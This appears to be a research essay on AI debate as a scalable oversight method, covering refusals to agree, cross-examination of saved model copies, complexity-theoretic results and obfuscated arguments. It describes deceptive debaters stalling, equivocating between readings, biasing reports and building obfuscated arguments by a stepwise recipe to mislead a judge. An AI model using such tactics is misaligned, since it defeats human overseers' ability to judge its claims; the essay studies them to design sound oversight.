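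Cloos (2009), in *Williamson on Evidence Neutrality*, drops the requirement that evidence be true. Cloos proposes that inquirers should agree on whether a proposition is relevant to the question, taking into account the methods that support it, but needn't agree on whether it is true. For example, some metaphysicians deny that mountains exist, but they can still agree that the existence of mountains, if it were a fact, would support the claim that there are mountains in Switzerland.

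This moves the veto to a later stage. In Cloos's example, two people agree that 40 million Americans lack health insurance but disagree about whether this shows a need for reform, because one of them thinks that many of the uninsured don't want insurance. Cloos wants them to settle that disagreement by looking at the evidence behind it, but a sceptic can refuse at that stage too.

### What the judge gets from this

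On Williamson's view, what the judge already knows remains evidence even if a debater refuses to agree to it. If Bob refuses to accept that 7 is prime, a judge who can check it should keep it in the evidence base and ignore his refusal. The rule that agreed claims are true does not imply that *only* agreed claims are true, but a judge used to relying on agreement may forget this.

Equating evidence with knowledge, as Williamson does, adds almost nothing when the judge can't check a claim. Alice may know that the tests pass, but the judge knows only that she said so and that Bob wouldn't accept it. If Bob refuses every claim, true or false, his refusal gives no information, and the judge can rely only on however much they already trusted Alice's word. A deceptive Alice could say "I know the tests pass" just as firmly. A judge therefore can't use Williamson's theory to pick a winner, though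 the theory may still be right about what evidence is.

Weatherson's proposals are more useful here. The judge can refuse to argue about rules. If Bob accepts that the patch fails on 29 February 2028 but won't accept that this counts against it, the judge can draw the inference without him. Whoever runs the debate can also decide beforehand that a certain test program's output will count, before either debater knows what it will be. But Weatherson's remedy for stubborn doubters, leaving them out of the community, doesn't work in a debate, because excluding Bob would leave the judge with only Alice's word.

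Weatherson's more modest suggestion does apply to AI debate. Evidence Neutrality can be something to aim for even if nobody fully achieves it, just as a speaker can follow the rule "adjust your voice to the size of the room" without knowing the exact size. A judge who follows this advice would press the debaters for common ground, but would still have to decide the case when they offered none. The question in AI debate is then what should happen to a debater who refuses to agree.

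### The debater who wouldn't answer

The OpenAI team encountered this kind of debater in its 2019 physics experiments. Barnes and colleagues give an example from a debate about melting ice. The honest debater had just secured a point of agreement ("Excellent, we agree") and tried to extend it by asking whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. Instead of answering, the deceptive debater asked what "density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked a question of its own. According to Barnes and colleagues, it was pretending not to understand in order to stall and take control of the discussion.

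The request for clarification was reasonable, though. Whether the overall density changes matters to the physics, and an honest debater might well have asked the same thing. The judge could see only the words, not the debater's reason for asking. Barnes and colleagues chose not to make debaters lose whenever they were ambiguous for a similar reason, which was that honest debaters can't avoid ambiguity either when they have so little space.

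Abram Demski's 2020 essay on how to judge debates includes an invented dialogue in which a debater wins by refusing to explain its answer. Two AIs are again debating the total of his list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two at a time. The first AI says the total is 92. When the second asks for support, the first replies that it has no incentive to give any. The second then says that the total is 91 and that the two halves of the list come to 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but won't say which half is wrong. It says the debate is too short for anyone to add up the whole list, so the judge will have to rely on trust, and the judge trusts whoever answers first because the first speaker can pick the true answer.

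Demski was testing a rule under which the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. If neither does, the judge votes for whichever answer seems more likely. Every extra statement therefore gives the opponent something else to attack. The second AI made three claims that the first could attack, while the first AI gave only a total that nobody could check and an accusation.

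Part of the problem comes from the judge's bias towards the first speaker. Vanessa Kosoy suggested using questions with a fixed set of answers and assigning each debater a side, which Demski agreed would greatly reduce his concern. But this doesn't give either debater a reason to explain its answer. Paul Christiano proposed that the judge favour a debater who justifies a claim over one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's justification. The first AI would then lose unless it disputed one of the second AI's subtotals, 50 or 41. If it disputed the 50, the second AI would have to split that half again, and they would soon reach two numbers that the judge could add.

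### Three ways to make refusal cost something

Barnes and colleagues' structured rounds deal with plain evasion by making a debater concede or challenge each objection, without changing the subject. Both debaters also have to build an argument of their own. The team wanted this because they had noticed that debates went worse when the deceptive debater set out a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it. Without this requirement, a sceptical debater could also reject everything and risk nothing.

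Bob can still challenge every objection. Whether this hurts him depends on who chooses the objection to debate in the next round. Say Alice raises ten objections, nine sound and one weak, and Bob challenges them all. If Alice chooses, she picks a sound one and should win. If Bob chooses, as the 2020 rules let a deceptive debater do, he picks the weak one, and his nine unreasonable refusals don't hurt him. If a coin toss decides who chooses, Bob gets the weak objection half the time.

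A coin toss also lets a deceptive debater return to the same question every time it wins the toss. Barnes and Christiano's "recursion payment" penalizes this by deducting points each time a debater pursues a dispute. At 0.02 points a time, a debater that asks the same question ten times loses 0.2 points.

Payments also help the judge distinguish a debater who only says "I don't accept that" from one who is willing to contest the claim. If Bob rejects twenty of Alice's claims and won't pay to dispute any of them, the judge has some reason to discount his rejections. However, the payment rule doesn't settle what the judge should believe when neither side pays. If the judge accepts Alice's claims by default, Bob has to pay 0.4 points to dispute all twenty. If the judge treats them as unproven, Alice has to pay 0.4 points to establish them, while Bob pays nothing for refusing. The payment deters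 a sceptical debater only in the first case, but then the judge is again trusting unchallenged claims.

The third remedy stops debaters from using a claim they refuse to affirm. Suppose Alice asks Bob whether he agrees with a claim, and he replies that it is badly framed and isn't really true or false. Barnes and colleagues argue that he shouldn't then be able to use that claim in his own argument, because Alice can show the judge his answer. For example, if Bob won't say whether the tests pass, he can't later argue that they pass only because none of them uses a leap day.

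This works only against a debater who needs the claim. If Bob never relies on the tests, he loses nothing by refusing to discuss them, which is another reason to make both sides build arguments. In games where one AI proposes a solution and the other only criticises it, the critic may have no argument of its own to lose. Barnes and colleagues thought that a sufficiently evasive debater might be the main threat to their scheme, but hoped that such a debater would eventually have to say something specific to win.

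The rule can also catch an honest debater who thinks the question is badly framed. Barnes and Christiano's later version helps because the judge decides which of two answers is better, without having to call either one true, and a debater who dislikes the opponent's answer may offer an alternative. So Bob can reject the wording of "the tests pass", but he has to supply something better, such as "the old tests pass and the new one fails".

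### How a court treats a party who won't concede

US federal courts have long dealt with stubborn opponents through Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets one party send the other a written request to admit a fact, such as that a signature is genuine. If the other party doesn't answer or object within 30 days, the court treats the fact as admitted. A party who does answer must admit the fact, specifically deny it, or explain in detail why they can do neither. They can say they don't know only after making a reasonable inquiry. An admission settles the matter for that case, unless the court allows the party to withdraw it.

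Under Rule 37(c)(2), if a party refuses to admit a fact and the other side later proves it, the other side can ask the court to make the refusing party pay the reasonable cost of proving it, including lawyers' fees. The court must agree unless an exception applies, such as when the refusing party had reasonable grounds to think it might win on the point, or when the fact was of no substantial importance.

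A recursion payment is cruder than Rule 37 because it falls on whoever wants to continue the dispute, even if that debater turns out to be right. Christiano mentioned a later version of the debate rules that is closer to Rule 37, in which a debater who has made an untenable claim is eventually penalized for it.

Courts can also accept some facts without the parties' agreement, so an unreasonable opponent can't block them, as in Williamson's account. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may take judicial notice of a fact, which means accepting it without proof, if it isn't open to reasonable dispute. The fact must be generally known in the court's area, or the judge must be able to confirm it from a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. For example, a judge could take judicial notice that 29 February 2024 was a Thursday.

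The comparison with lawsuits fails in two ways. First, Rule 37 applies only after somebody has proved the fact, with documents, experts and witnesses who risk prosecution if they lie under oath. A debate judge may never find out whether Bob's refusal was justified. Rule 201 is similarly limited to facts the judge can confirm, but developers want debate for facts that are beyond the judge's ability to check. (An outside check can settle some claims, such as whether tests pass.) Second, if a company in a lawsuit admits something false because it missed a deadline, the company bears most of the loss, and the court has still resolved the dispute. The developers who run an AI debate want to know whether the patch works, so a false admission by Bob defeats the purpose.

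### The price of holding out

Any penalty for refusing to agree applies to honest debaters as well as obstructive ones. Suppose Bob loses 10 points if one of Alice's claims enters the evidence base. If he concedes the claim, he loses the 10 points. If he disputes it, the judge decides, and Bob loses the 10 points plus a penalty if the judge sides with Alice. With no penalty, he should always dispute the claim, because the judge might reject it. With a penalty of 10 points, he does better by conceding whenever the judge would side with Alice more than half the time.

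The penalty works well with a good judge. If the judge would accept Alice's true claims 90% of the time after a dispute and her false ones 30% of the time, any penalty between about 1.1 and 23 points gives Bob reason to concede the true claims and dispute the false ones. With a weaker judge, who accepts true claims 60% of the time and false ones 55% of the time, the penalty has to lie between about 6.7 and 8.2 points, and nobody would know the percentages well enough to choose a penalty in that range.

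Some false claims are also more persuasive than some true ones. If a false claim would convince the judge 75% of the time and a true one 60% of the time, any penalty that gives Bob a reason to concede the true claim also gives him a reason to concede the false one. A penalty of 7 points gets him to concede the true claim, but he would then lose 12.75 points on average by disputing the false one and only 10 by conceding it. An honest Bob would dispute it anyway and lose more often. Training that rewards winning would gradually teach him to concede, and the judge would then have a false claim among the agreed facts.

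A judge who demands too little agreement has the opposite problem. Williamson's handbook chapter describes a similar balance within a single mind, where setting the threshold for belief too high means learning too little and setting it too low lets in too many errors. Believing nothing avoids false beliefs entirely, but Williamson calls it dysfunctional because people and animals need knowledge to act on. A judge who admits only what Bob accepts could likewise have to give a verdict with no evidence.

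The exception in Rule 37 for reasonable refusals would ease the pressure on honest debaters, but the judge would have to know which refusals were reasonable. Letting debaters answer with probabilities is easier for the judge. Suppose Bob thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and is scored with the logarithmic rule that Barnes and Christiano's rules allow. If he answers 70%, he can expect to lose about 0.61 points when the judge resolves the claim. If he gives in and answers 99%, he can expect to lose about 1.39. He therefore does better by expressing as much doubt as he has. A sceptical debater who answers 50% to everything does worse than an honest one, at least on claims that deserve confidence. If Bob thinks a claim is 95% likely, he can expect to lose about 0.69 points by answering 50% and about 0.20 by answering truthfully.

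The sceptical debater therefore loses about half a point on each such claim the judge resolves, and nothing on claims the judge never reaches.

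## Can cross-examination pin down what was agreed?

Two debaters can willingly accept the same sentence but mean different claims by it. For example, Alice and Bob might agree that "the tests pass" while referring to different tests. The mismatch may be an innocent misunderstanding, but a deceptive debater can also create it on purpose.

Barnes and colleagues describe the trick using a claim X with two reasonable readings: X1, which is true but doesn't support the conclusion Y, and X2, which supports Y but is false. The deceptive debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. It says it meant X1 if the opponent attacks X, and X2 if the opponent attacks the step from X to Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

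The trick works especially well on a judge who relies on agreement. Bob reads X as X1, which he knows is true, so he accepts X, as an honest debater should. The judge adds X to the evidence, and Alice then uses it as if Bob had accepted X2.

### The iceberg's displacement

One of the OpenAI team's physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

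Suppose the iceberg contains one cubic metre of ice, weighing 900 kg, and a 0.1 cubic metre air bubble entirely below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 0.9 cubic metres of water both before and after the air escapes.

| Volume below the waterline (cubic metres) | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
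|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Air | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 |

"The iceberg's displacement increases" is therefore true of the ice alone but false of the ice and its air together. The water would spill over only if the total displacement increased. If Bob accepts the sentence thinking of the ice alone, he has agreed to something true, but Alice can use his agreement to argue that the water will spill over.

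Bob could ask which reading Alice meant if there were only two, but Barnes and colleagues list several more. The displacement "due to" the iceberg could be the volume of ice under the waterline or the water displaced by the iceberg's weight. "Weight" could mean the downward force or mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The displacement could also include air as well as water. The trick is most dangerous when a description that rules out every convenient alternative would be too long for the judge to read.

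Bob can try to explain the switch to the judge, but he has 250 characters and the judge isn't a physicist. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. Their rules also let debaters number a passage and refer back to it, with a guarantee that the number points to the exact text, but this settles only how the passage was worded.

### Questioning a saved copy

Their remedy was cross-examination, which works as follows.

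1. Alice writes a claim, and the system saves a copy of her as she was at that moment.
2. Later, Bob writes a question about the claim, in at most 200 characters. He can also ask about an objection or an earlier answer.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters, without seeing anything that happened after the claim.
4. Bob may repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to use.
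5. Instead of making an argument, Bob shows the judge the question and the answer.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what Bob decides to show. Language models are also easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that developers can query the same model again after removing messages from the debate from its context, the text it reads before replying.

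The saved copy is useful because it has no information about which part of the argument Bob will attack. Barnes and colleagues show this with a debate about prime numbers, in which the deceptive debater has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10. It can add the three primes up to 5 to two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, and the total counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7, so the total is four.

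The honest debater asks a copy to define the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

### What the copy can answer

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.

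If the copies consistently say "only the ice", he attacks the conclusion, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean total displacement has increased. If they consistently say "ice and air", he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Either way, he can quote the answer if Alice later changes her meaning.

If the copies give inconsistent answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. If ten copies each choose between the two readings by tossing a coin, the chance that they all choose the same one is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%, so Bob will almost certainly find a contradiction.

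The copies may also refuse to answer, or say that neither reading is right. Barnes and colleagues hope Bob can then rephrase the question to meet the copies' objection and, if the copies still refuse, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. This is the weakest part of the remedy, since an honest debater may refuse too.

Inconsistency isn't always a sign of dishonesty. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception by language models, distinguishes three behaviors: hallucination, in which a model is consistently wrong; guessing, in which its answers vary without a pattern; and deception, which it treats as strategic inconsistency. Copies that saw the same messages and still disagree may just be guessing. It is more suspicious if every copy says "only the ice" but Alice says "ice and air" once Bob has attacked her conclusion, because she changed her answer when doing so became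 useful. A debater who sincerely believes something false will answer consistently, so cross-examination alone won't expose the error.

### A pool of commitments

Barnes and colleagues also saw a use for cross-examination before the main debate. The debaters can make each other commit to claims, and the judge can take the claims that both accept to be true.

For the calendar patch, Bob could ask Alice's copy which tests she means, and Alice could ask Bob's copy the same. If Alice means the project's 212 existing tests and Bob also counts a new one for leap days, "the tests pass" should stay out of the pool. But "the 212 existing tests pass on the final version of the patch" could go in if both accept it.

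Early commitment also makes it harder to agree for tactical reasons, since neither debater knows yet how the argument will develop. A deceptive debater can still do so, because it already knows which answer it has to defend and can guess which claims will help. A claim in the pool can also be false. Cross-examination can establish that both sides mean the 212 existing tests, but someone has to run those tests to check a claim about their results.

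The 2020 rules let debaters ask about claims, objections and earlier answers, but they don't mention concessions. If Bob stayed silent, there is no statement of his to ask about, so somebody has to put the claim directly to a copy of him to find out what he accepted. Alice may not want to do this if the misunderstanding helps her. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the judge can also question copies of both debaters, and so could ask Bob's copy what he took the claim to mean.

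In the comments on the writeup, a member of the team goes further and defines the meaning of a debater's question by how a snapshot of that debater would answer questions about it. The team member is less sure how to treat the original question, which comes from a human. The human can clarify it, but it isn't obvious whether its meaning should include things the human didn't know when asking.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

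Cross-examination also increases the range of questions that debate can settle in theory. In Irving and colleagues' original result, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, while the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Debate can then decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate without cross-examination can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by searching through all possible debates, using only about as much memory as it takes to store one transcript.

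With cross-examination, debate can decide every problem in NEXP. When the answer to one of these problems is yes, it has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a question with 100 symbols might need a proof with around 2^100 symbols. NEXP contains PSPACE and is widely believed to be larger.

Suppose a short program describes a network of 2^100 points and says which points are linked. Alice claims that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The proof would be a list of 2^100 colours, too long for anyone to read. If the judge asks one copy of Alice about two linked points, it can name two different colours even if no valid colouring exists. But if the judge asks two copies about one point each, and neither hears the other's question, neither can adjust its answer to fit the other's. If all the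 copies follow a single plan, that plan gives each point a fixed colour. If no valid colouring exists, the plan must give at least one linked pair the same colour. Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can work out how the copies will answer and tell the judge which pair to ask about.

Barnes and colleagues give a similar argument about a computation with 2^n steps. Alice claims a false final state. Bob has her describe the state at the halfway point, challenges one half, and repeats the process on that half. If she can write out each state in full, 20 halvings are enough to find one wrong step among about a million.

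If the states are too long to write out, Alice's description of the midpoint may fit a huge number of them. She can then say she meant a state that follows from the beginning if Bob challenges the first half, or one that leads to her conclusion if he challenges the second. So Bob asks copies of Alice from the start of the debate for single bits of the state at particular steps. Those copies don't know which half he will challenge, so if they answer consistently, their answers fix a complete record of the computation in advance. Bob can find the error in that record and show the judge the few bits involved.

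The essay *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that a result like this means a human judge has a strategy to follow for any problem in the class. If the judge follows it and knows that the AI systems are playing optimally, the judge would be right to trust their answer, but still couldn't verify it independently. One commenter objects that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems this hard, so the result doesn't show that any real system is safe. Another replies that trained models are never literally optimal, but that knowing what would happen if they were is still useful.

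Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that cross-examination can reduce the judge's work when the debaters are more realistic. In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to where he thinks she made a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The judge's work depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human, and the number of such questions stays constant however long the computation is. In their protocol without cross-examination, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

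*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses cross-examination to limit how many bits of the transcript the judge has to read. For a computation built from simple logical operations, that count grows at most with the logarithm of the number of operations. For a million operations, it is about 20 bits times a constant. But the honest debater has to know where the mistake is, so cross-examination doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find it.

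### Copies that have to coordinate

Barnes and colleagues doubted that debaters would settle into stable behaviour during training. A debater has a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent, but it also needs its copies to give the same answers. The opponent may be a copy too, so anything that helps a debater's copies coordinate may also help the opponent predict them.

Barnes and colleagues thought that debate with cross-examination probably had no equilibrium, although they didn't prove it. They illustrated the reason with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they have no secret way to coordinate. If one team always plays rock, its opponents know this and play paper. If the teammates choose at random instead, they match only one time in three. They would then do better to agree on rock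 again, and the cycle restarts.

That would weaken their argument for honesty, which is about the strategies that training would eventually reach. Li and colleagues' more recent protocol avoids this problem because honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, but its guarantee relies on recursion. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, describes cross-examination and the other protocols it lists as insufficient in some way. One of its open problems is to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments.

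A second weakness is that the questioner can pick the most damaging of ten answers. Suppose Alice is honest, but each of her copies has a 5% chance of wording its answer badly. The chance that at least one of ten independent answers is bad is 1 - 0.95^10, or about 40%. A deceptive Bob can then show the judge only that answer. Showing the judge a tally of all ten would help, since the judge could tell one odd answer from a five-five split, and a tally takes only one line.

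The wording of the question also matters. David Africa, a former competitive debater who has run AI debate experiments, writes in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that AI debaters tend to agree too readily. A copy with this habit might say yes to both "You meant only the ice, didn't you?" and "You meant the ice and the air, didn't you?" Barnes and colleagues' iceberg question avoids this by offering both readings at once.

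Copies could also coordinate without communicating, if each can predict how the debate will go and choose whichever reading will be more useful. Bob can reduce this risk by asking his question before choosing his line of attack, but he may not know what to ask. The NEXP argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows because they are copies. One commenter doubts this, comparing the debaters to two copies of a person racing to solve different puzzles, who would each learn little about the other's puzzle while working on their own. Someone replying to the comment suggests letting the debaters share the model's internal activations as well as its weights, but accepts that the details are uncertain.

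Cross-examination can also miss small distortions when the answer is a matter of degree. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice reports a 3/4 probability that a human would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can shift every report slightly in the same direction and win almost as often. They propose also letting Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent reports. Checking 100 reports together would catch a consistent shift about ten times smaller than checking them one at a time would, but it would give the judge more work.

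### Substitutes for human debaters

American policy debate, a competitive school and college format, includes cross-examination. In the high-school version, an opponent gets three minutes to question each speaker after their opening speech. But the speaker remembers the whole debate so far and can tailor the answers to it. Barnes and colleagues needed a way to imitate a speaker who hadn't heard the later arguments.

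The first substitute was good-faith backtracking. If Bob gets an answer he didn't expect, the debaters go back to the round his question was about. Alice confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to choose different moves. Once they complete a debate without backtracking, each has been able to predict every answer that mattered, which has much the same effect as committing to the answers in advance. However, a debater who is about to lose could backtrack forever, so the method works only if both debaters cooperate.

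The second substitute, which was untested, uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both debaters write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner reads the debate and notes up to the statement in question, then answers the same question independently. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate and tries to guess which of the two answers came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

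A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a deceptive debater with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by challenging any answer. The commenter called this a fatal flaw and suggested using yes-or-no questions instead, with the challenger winning if the two partners' answers differ. But partners could agree to say yes to everything, and a challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might well disagree. Randomly reversing the question, so that one partner hears "Is it a dog?" and the other hears "Is it not a dog?", would defeat the always-yes strategy unless the partners could spot the reversal.

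### Tests with language models

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but gave no success rates. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with language models. Their system reads a model's explanation of its answer and writes yes-or-no questions that might expose a contradiction, along with the answers a consistent model would give.

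In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. In the model's explanation, the Jewish guest is "giving items", but its answer is the Sikh guest. The system breaks the explanation into short statements and asks whether donating items implies giving items. Answering yes contradicts the model's choice.

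Villa and colleagues tried the system on 20 questions from a dataset about social bias. Three human annotators rated each follow-up question, giving full marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The best version made two attempts at a follow-up per question. At least two annotators gave full marks to 45% of these attempts, 25% scored lower, and the other 30% failed to produce a usable question and expected answer. The best version that relied on a language model alone failed only 6.7% of the time, but just 38.3% of its attempts got full marks. Among the questions actually produced, about 64% of those from the best version got full marks, compared with 41% of those from the language model alone.

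Even the better system wrote poor questions more than a third of the time, though the test used only 20 starting questions and language models that are now old. The system's questions tended to be better when the explanation had more sentences. This could be a problem in a debate with a 250-character limit, where a deceptive debater has an incentive to be brief. The experiment had no opposing debater and no judge, so it measured the quality of the questions but not whether they led to better verdicts.

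There is some evidence that a judge shouldn't do the questioning alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on consultancy, in which a judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debate. With human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The judges could ask anything, but there was no opposing debater who knew which questions to ask.

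## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

Cross-examination can stop Alice from changing what she meant, but Bob still has to find a flaw in her argument. Sometimes he can't, even when he knows her conclusion is false and would gain by proving it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a deceptive debater can often use an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no fix.

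### A number nobody can factor

A simple illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Its makers multiplied two primes to get it, and nobody has published those primes. A computer can still quickly confirm that the number isn't prime, because some tests can detect this without finding the factors.

Suppose Alice has to defend the false answer that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one claim is false. But Alice chose X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true, and anyone who could reliably tell which was false could factor RSA-2048. If Bob guesses, Alice splits the range he picked in two, and he has to guess again.

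In his own argument, Bob says that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it finds that a number isn't prime. Alice can answer exactly as he did, by saying that one of the steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so Alice's failure to find an error in his argument is stronger evidence than his failure to find one in hers. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike.

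### One false claim in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false conclusion, F. She picks a claim A that is 50% likely to be true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If both were true, F would follow. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false when A is true, and the first is false when A is false. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

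Alice now has to support each of these claims in turn. The obvious way to support A would be to pick another 50% claim, B, and assert "B" and "if B, then A". But B might be false even if A is true, which would give Bob extra errors to find. She asserts these two claims instead:

| | If B, then A | If "if B, then A" is true, then A |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | true | true |
| A is false, B is true | false | true |
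| A is false, B is false | true | false |

A true claim now rests on two true claims, and a false claim rests on one true and one false. Alice can support "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third 50% claim. After k such steps, the argument rests on 2^k claims, only one of which is false. At depth 10 there are 1,024 claims, so checking one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

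The same trick works in ordinary language. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough that, even if false, it could help her support her answer. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those two claims in the same way. Eventually she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

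### A ball on a string

One of the physics problems was about a ball on a string attached to a pole. Barnes and Christiano drew the dishonest argument as a tree, in which each answer rests on the answers to smaller questions below it. They couldn't tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and saw no easy way to find it without going through every part. A commenter noticed that the honest debater had doubted each part equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

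Honest arguments were unwieldy too. Barnes and Christiano drew some for comparison, and there were already around 30 parts with less than half of the tree filled in. The biggest disagreement at the bottom was over whether a claim was almost certain or only 96% likely. This difference matters because an argument that needs 30 independent steps, each 96% likely, has about a 29% chance of being correct at every step. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. An honest debater arguing about icebergs would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular step, because the debater hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it.

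### What the judge can learn

Suppose the judge faces an argument with 1,024 claims, all of which have to be true. Either the argument is sound, or it is obfuscated and one claim is false. Even if it is obfuscated, a randomly chosen claim has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, so finding that the claim is true multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only about 1.001. To raise the odds tenfold, the judge would have to check 922 different claims without finding an error.

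Bob's silence about a claim is just as uninformative. If he can challenge only one claim, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one, even though he is honest and wants to win. The earlier calculations assumed an opponent who catches at least half of false claims.

A judge who treats agreed claims as true does even worse. If the judge asks about any single claim, Bob has to say it is almost certainly true. If the judge counts each such answer as agreement and adds all 1,024 claims to the evidence base, F follows from them. Bob's truthful answers have then helped to prove a conclusion he knows is false.

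A commenter suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. However, his suspicion may come from having worked through many physics problems. He may feel that her approach makes things messy and that another would be cleaner, but he can't easily turn that feeling into an argument a layperson can check.

### The limit for debaters with ordinary computers

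The results that extend debate to PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could use their expertise to navigate arguments far too long to write out, but they now call that hope overly optimistic. They write that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

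MA stands for Merlin-Arthur, where Merlin is a powerful but untrusted prover and Arthur is an ordinary computer that can make random choices. A problem is in MA if, whenever the answer is yes, Merlin can write a proof that Arthur can check in polynomial time with little chance of error. In debate, this means the judge can trust an argument only if the debaters could write it out in full, or if a wrong version would contain so many errors that random checks would find one.

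If developers can check the whole argument, they hardly need a debate. They could have both debaters write out their full arguments, then use a model trained to imitate a human checker to check every step. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 has a similar limit. It avoids obfuscated arguments by dropping recursion, so a debater defending a piece of software has to document in detail how and why every part of it works.

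Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert uses concepts the layperson doesn't have, and may trust them because they have worked well before. A debater who has to argue without those concepts ends up with a much longer argument, and can't use its expertise to find errors in it.

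### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing what

Barnes and Christiano's revised rules at least let Bob state his position accurately. Suppose Alice claims that A and B are both true and that together they refute his answer. Bob is sure they can't both be true, but he doesn't know which is false. If he gives each a 50% probability and the judge treats them as independent, he seems to allow a 25% chance that Alice is right. Under the revised rules, debaters therefore take Alice's earlier answers as given. Bob can then say that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true, so the chance of both is zero.

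He can do the same for 1,024 claims. He gives the first a probability of 1,023/1,024, the second 1,022/1,023 if the first is true, and so on down to the last, which must be false if all the others are true. These probabilities represent exactly what he knows. But a deceptive Bob could give the same numbers in reply to a sound argument, and the judge would have to check most of the claims to tell whether he was lying.

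### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening reward that is larger on average the more probable Bob makes her answer.
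2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
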